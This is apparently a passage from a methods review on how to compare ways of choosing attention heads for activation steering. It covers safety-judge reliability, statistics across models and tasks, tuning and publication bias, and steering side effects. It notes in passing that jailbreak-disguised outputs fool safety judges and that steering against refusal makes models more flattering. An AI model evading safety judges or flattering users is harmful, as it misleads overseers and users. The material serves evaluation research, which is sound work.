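Safety judges are also sensitive to how an output is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as a different style, could raise the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. If 30% of outputs were truly unsafe, a shift that large in one selector's outputs would create a false gap of about 7 points between the selectors' measured unsafe rates. That is larger than activation patching's average lead over probes across all of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues'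 settings, which was 6 points.

### How well judges do on steered text

Judges do well on steered text when the categories are clear. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), GPT-4o judged whether the model had wrongly refused a request, and agreed with a human on 248 of 250 responses. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), a Llama judge classified whether the target concept was present with 94% accuracy. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) labeled outputs as having too little steering, successful steering or too much steering. Its automated labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

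Ratings of quality are less consistent. AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, supplied judge prompts that many later studies use for fluency and relevance. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.58 between those judges' ratings and human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between one human and another. People often disagree, however. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two annotators reviewed a judge's labels for sentiment, topic, formality and fluency, and they disagreed on at least one of the four for 47 of 100 texts. This disagreement is a problem for selector comparisons, which usually rely on fluency ratings to avoid mistaking garbled text for safe text.

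Sankaranarayanan and colleagues checked their judge against one annotator, using about 200 answers for each type of judgement, half of them accepted by the judge. For refusal, the judge was 84% accurate. The published accuracy and F1 score imply that the annotator rejected about 27 of the 100 answers the judge had counted as successes and accepted about 5 of the 100 it had counted as failures. For fluency, the judge instead tended to be too strict, and the annotator accepted about 28 of the roughly 100 answers it had rejected. These figures are broken down by task, not by selector, so they can't rule out judge errors that create a false gap between selectors.

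Two safety judges can also agree on most responses overall but disagree on many of the ones that either flags as unsafe. Suppose they label 1,000 steered responses, most of them obviously safe, and agree on 950. If both flag the same 80 as unsafe and each flags another 25 that the other passes, they agree on only 80 of the 130 responses that at least one of them flagged.

A judge's reliability also depends on the type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that judges were more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance. They also found that different judges often disagreed about the same output.

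*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. Its dataset contains 6,642 responses to harmful requests, most of them disguised by jailbreak attacks. One automated judge had labelled every response harmful, but human labellers rated 5,205 of them harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, other safety judges were right only slightly more than half the time. These were hard cases by design, since the first judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals, so the figures don't apply to steered text in general. But a validation set full of obvious refusals makes a judge look more accurate than it is on the doubtful outputs that can decide a comparison. On some kinds of request the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong, so using several judges doesn't remove the need for human labels.

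A separate problem is that leaving out outputs the judge can't score can inflate a selector's success rate. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered one model toward 50 behaviours with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and treated refusals, and outputs to which the judge gave no clear number, as missing. Suppose a selector garbles 20 of 100 outputs beyond scoring and succeeds on 60 of the other 80. Its success rate is 60%, but leaving out those 20 raises it to 75%.

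Even an accurate judge may measure something other than safety. For refusal, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the model on harmless requests and asked the judge whether the new answer was more hesitant than the old one. Steering therefore succeeded when it made the model more reluctant to help with harmless requests, which would count as a failure on a test of over-refusal. The task shows which heads can produce refusal, but not which selector would make a model refuse the right requests.

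### From nine settings to a tenth

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments are broad enough to show how much one selector's lead over another can vary. The table gives the success rate with heads chosen by activation patching minus the rate with heads chosen by probes. Each of the nine figures is an average over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, all using difference-in-means steering.

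| Model | Refusal | Less flattery | Writing in verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| OLMo-13B | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The mean lead is 0.137 and the standard deviation s is 0.107. If the nine figures were independent draws from a bell curve, the 95% interval for the average lead would be

0.137 ± 2.31 × s / √9, or 0.05 to 0.22

A developer with a new model and task needs a different interval, for the lead in one more setting:

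0.137 ± 2.31 × s × √(1 + 1/9), or −0.12 to 0.40

Activation patching is therefore better on average, but probes have about a one in eight chance of doing better in the next setting. Testing more settings would keep narrowing the interval for the average. The interval for the next setting would never become much narrower than the spread between settings, because that spread is real variation that more data wouldn't remove.

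These intervals are only illustrative. The nine settings share three models and three tasks, so they aren't independent, and they aren't a random sample of the models and behaviours that developers care about. The true uncertainty is probably larger.

The paper's significance test gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ for activation patching's advantage over probes across all steering methods. The test treats 3,240 pairs as independent, although they come from only 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. Neighbouring steering strengths tested on the same 50 prompts tend to give similar results, so the number of independent observations is far smaller. The p-value also does not show whether activation patching would outperform probes on a fourth model.

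The leads were largest on writing in verse, a task unrelated to safety. Without that task, the mean lead is 0.098, and its interval runs from about 0 to 0.20. Differences between the model averages account for about 14% of the variation in the leads, and differences between the task averages account for about 30%. The other 56% comes from particular combinations of model and task, or from chance. For example, activation patching had its weakest result on refusal in OLMo but one of its strongest on the same task in Qwen.

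Changing the steering method made more difference still.

| Steering method | Mean lead over probes | Settings ahead | Tied | Behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.137 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean steering | 0.016 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Trained vectors (ReFT) | 0.027 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The first-order theory predicts the small lead that causal selection has with trained vectors. Mean steering replaces a head's output with a multiple of its average output on the contrast prompts. At high strengths this moves the head far from any value that patching tested, which may be why the lead nearly disappears. Causal selection clearly wins with difference-in-means vectors, so a study that used only one steering method could have greatly overstated or understated its advantage.

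### More models or more prompts

The same reasoning shows how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose a selector's true lead varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the difference between two selectors on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.6. With M models and P prompts for each, the standard error of the average lead is

√( 0.10² / M + 0.6² / (M × P) )

Testing one model on 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 0.102. Testing the same model on 10,000 prompts lowers it only to 0.100, while splitting the original 1,000 prompts evenly across ten models lowers it to 0.037.

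If the lead also varies between benchmarks, the formula gains a term equal to that variation divided by the number of benchmarks. Adding models doesn't reduce this term. Ten closely related models also provide less information than ten unrelated ones, because their leads are likely to be similar. But a developer who will deploy one known model learns more from extra prompts on that model than from extra models, because the average over other models doesn't matter for that deployment.

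### Tuning, choosing and publishing

Testing on the data used for tuning makes any selector look better than it is, as happened in the secure-code comparison. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same 50 prompts per task to choose heads, build vectors and measure success. On those prompts, the best causal settings for reducing flattery with difference-in-means vectors succeeded every time on all three models. On a different dataset, they succeeded 10% to 30% of the time. Because this second test covered only the best causal settings, it doesn't show whether causal selection kept its lead over probes.

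Unequal tuning favours the selector that is tried at more settings. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points, roughly what 500 prompts would give. The best of the 20 scores would, on average, be about 3.7 points too high by chance, while the score of a selector tested at only one setting would have no such bias. In practice the settings are tested on the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Choosing the setting on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another avoids the problem.

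The number of selectors on each side also matters. If three causal selectors and one probe selector are equally good and differ only by chance, a causal one will come first three times out of four. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report how often at least one of their three causal selectors significantly beat a baseline in 18 comparisons per steering method, half against probes and half against random heads. The rate was 94% with difference-in-means vectors, 78% with mean steering and 44% with trained vectors. Their detailed results show that activation patching alone reached exactly the same percentages, so the other two causal selectors did not raise them. But against probes only, activation patching won 8 of 9 comparisons with difference-in-means vectors, 5 of 9 with mean steering and 3 of 9 with trained vectors.

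Selective publication could have a larger effect. Suppose two selectors are equally good, each study has a standard error of 3 points, and researchers publish only when the new selector leads by at least about two standard errors. Only one study in 40 would be published, and those studies would report an average lead of 7 points. How often this happens with head selectors is unknown. Still, most of the wins described here come from papers that introduced the winning selector, and a researcher whose new selector lost to probes would have less reason to write it up.

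### Following the letter instead of the meaning

A benchmark score can also improve for the wrong reason. In many multiple-choice tests, the model answers with a letter, and a steering vector built from such questions may push the model toward a letter instead of the idea in the answer.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested whether a steering vector controls the meaning of an answer or its letter by keeping the vector fixed and reassigning the letters. The main experiment used NormBank, a dataset of actions that are taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. The researchers built the vectors with A meaning taboo, B normal and C expected, then tried the other five assignments. A vector that favours "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it controls meaning, but should keep favouring C if it controls the letter.

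Ordinary difference-in-means steering mostly shifted the model toward an answer's letter rather than its meaning. Under the original assignment of letters to meanings, where the two effects can't be told apart, the vectors raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to the alternative by 4.63. After reassignment, the shift was between 3.00 and 4.13 toward the original letter, and between −0.97 and 2.18 toward the original meaning, so in some cases steering moved the model away from the intended answer. A version of ITI that chose heads by probe accuracy also favoured the letter over the meaning under all five new assignments, averaged over three models.

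The fault depends on how researchers collect the activations. When they recorded activations at the end of the situation's description, before the answer options appeared, steering had almost no effect on the answer letter. The fault also depends on the task. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, steering followed the meaning of the answers.

Causal selectors may be more exposed to this problem than probes. If M compares the probabilities of two letters, heads that change the letter will score highest, whatever the letter stands for. In the study's related test on steering directions, a direction built from the gradient of the letter scores produced about twice as large a shift toward the letter as a difference-in-means vector of the same length. Nobody has run the same test on the choice of heads, but it would be easy to score the heads under several letter assignments and check whether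 the ranking changes.

Free-form answers can also lead to a different conclusion from multiple choice. With published vectors for Llama-2 models, the refusal vector gave a large gain on the original multiple-choice questions but no measurable increase in refusal when the model wrote its own answers. For flattery, the multiple-choice score fell slightly while the written answers became more flattering. Three judges scored the written answers. Two annotators who didn't know which settings had produced the answers checked 180 of them, and a third settled disagreements. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with the human scores, so judge error is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

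### Behaviours that nobody meant to change

A judge that scores only the target behaviour will miss damage elsewhere. In their benchmark *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues measure this damage with a score they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − original score)² )

The average covers all the datasets that steering did not target. Squaring keeps gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also makes a 10-point gain count the same as a 10-point loss. A developer therefore needs the result for each dataset as well as the average.

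Steering often had large side effects. Steering against refusal, as an attacker would, tended to make models more flattering and more likely to prolong conversations. Scores on social behaviours like these fell by as much as 76%, while reasoning scores hardly changed. A study of head-selection methods that measured only reasoning or factual knowledge would have missed most of the harm.

The best steering method also changed with the target. On Llama-3.1-8B, ACE, which removes a difference-in-means direction from the activations, gained 7.9 units of benefit per unit of entanglement when the target was refusal. PCA, which adds the direction along which the activations vary most, gained 0.5. The order reversed for hallucination, where ACE gained 0.3 and PCA gained 1.8. These methods steer whole layers, so the results don't rank head selectors, but they are a good reason to doubt that any ranking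 from one target will hold for another.

Siu and colleagues' tuning procedure would suit a comparison of selectors. They tuned every method that adds a vector over the same grid of layers and strengths, and filtered out any setting that changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without the filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Two selectors tuned under different limits on side effects are therefore not comparable, even if both had the same number of tuning attempts.

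There is some evidence that causal selection can reduce general performance. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that the causal selectors that needed the fewest heads tended to lower MMLU scores the most. Steering every head at the lowest strength often worked well and hardly changed MMLU scores, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant.

### A study that could answer the general question

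A decisive study would compare eight ways of choosing heads. Two would be correlational (probe accuracy and a stronger score computed from recorded activations, such as REAL's), and three would be causal (knockout, activation patching and attribution patching). The other three would be random heads, to test whether selection helps at all; all heads, to test whether selection is necessary; and heads learned together with the intervention.

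The study would cross these selectors with three steering methods (difference-in-means vectors, trained vectors and scaling), ten models from at least four families, and six benchmarks, for a total of 1,440 combinations. The benchmarks should include jailbreaks, toxicity, flattery, truthfulness and secure code, with free-form answers wherever possible. If each combination were tuned over 20 settings with 50 prompts per setting, then tested on 300 new prompts, the models would generate about 1.9 million outputs. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generated 810,000, so the study would be expensive but feasible for a well-funded group.

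Every selector would rank the same set of heads in the same layers and get the same number of tuning attempts, starting from a strength close to zero. The researchers would compare selectors at equal levels of side effects, for example by using Siu and colleagues' filter, rather than at equal values of α. Before seeing any results, they would name one causal and one correlational selector as the main comparison, and they would publish the results for every combination.

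At least two automated judges would score each output, along with unit tests or other programs where the task allows. People would label a separate sample from each selector. Each sample would include outputs the judges had passed as safe, since flagged outputs alone can't show how much harm the judges miss. With 100 truly unsafe outputs per selector, the standard error of a sensitivity near 90% is 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a judge that catches only 70% of one selector's unsafe outputs.

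The study would report safety, over-refusal and capability side by side in its main results. When outputs must be both safe and useful, it would count the outputs that are both instead of multiplying two averages. It would also run the parts of *SteeringSafety* that test behaviors the steering doesn't target.

The analysis would treat models and benchmarks, rather than prompts, as the units. One simple way to do this is to draw whole models and whole benchmarks at random with replacement many times, recompute the average lead each time, and see how much it varies. The study should also report the range of leads to expect in a new setting.

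To support the reliability claim, the researchers would also need to decide which selector to recommend using nine of the models, then check whether it wins on the tenth. They would repeat this with each model set aside in turn, then do the same with the benchmarks. If causal selection won on average but often lost on the models set aside, the developer would still have to test both selectors on the model they plan to steer.
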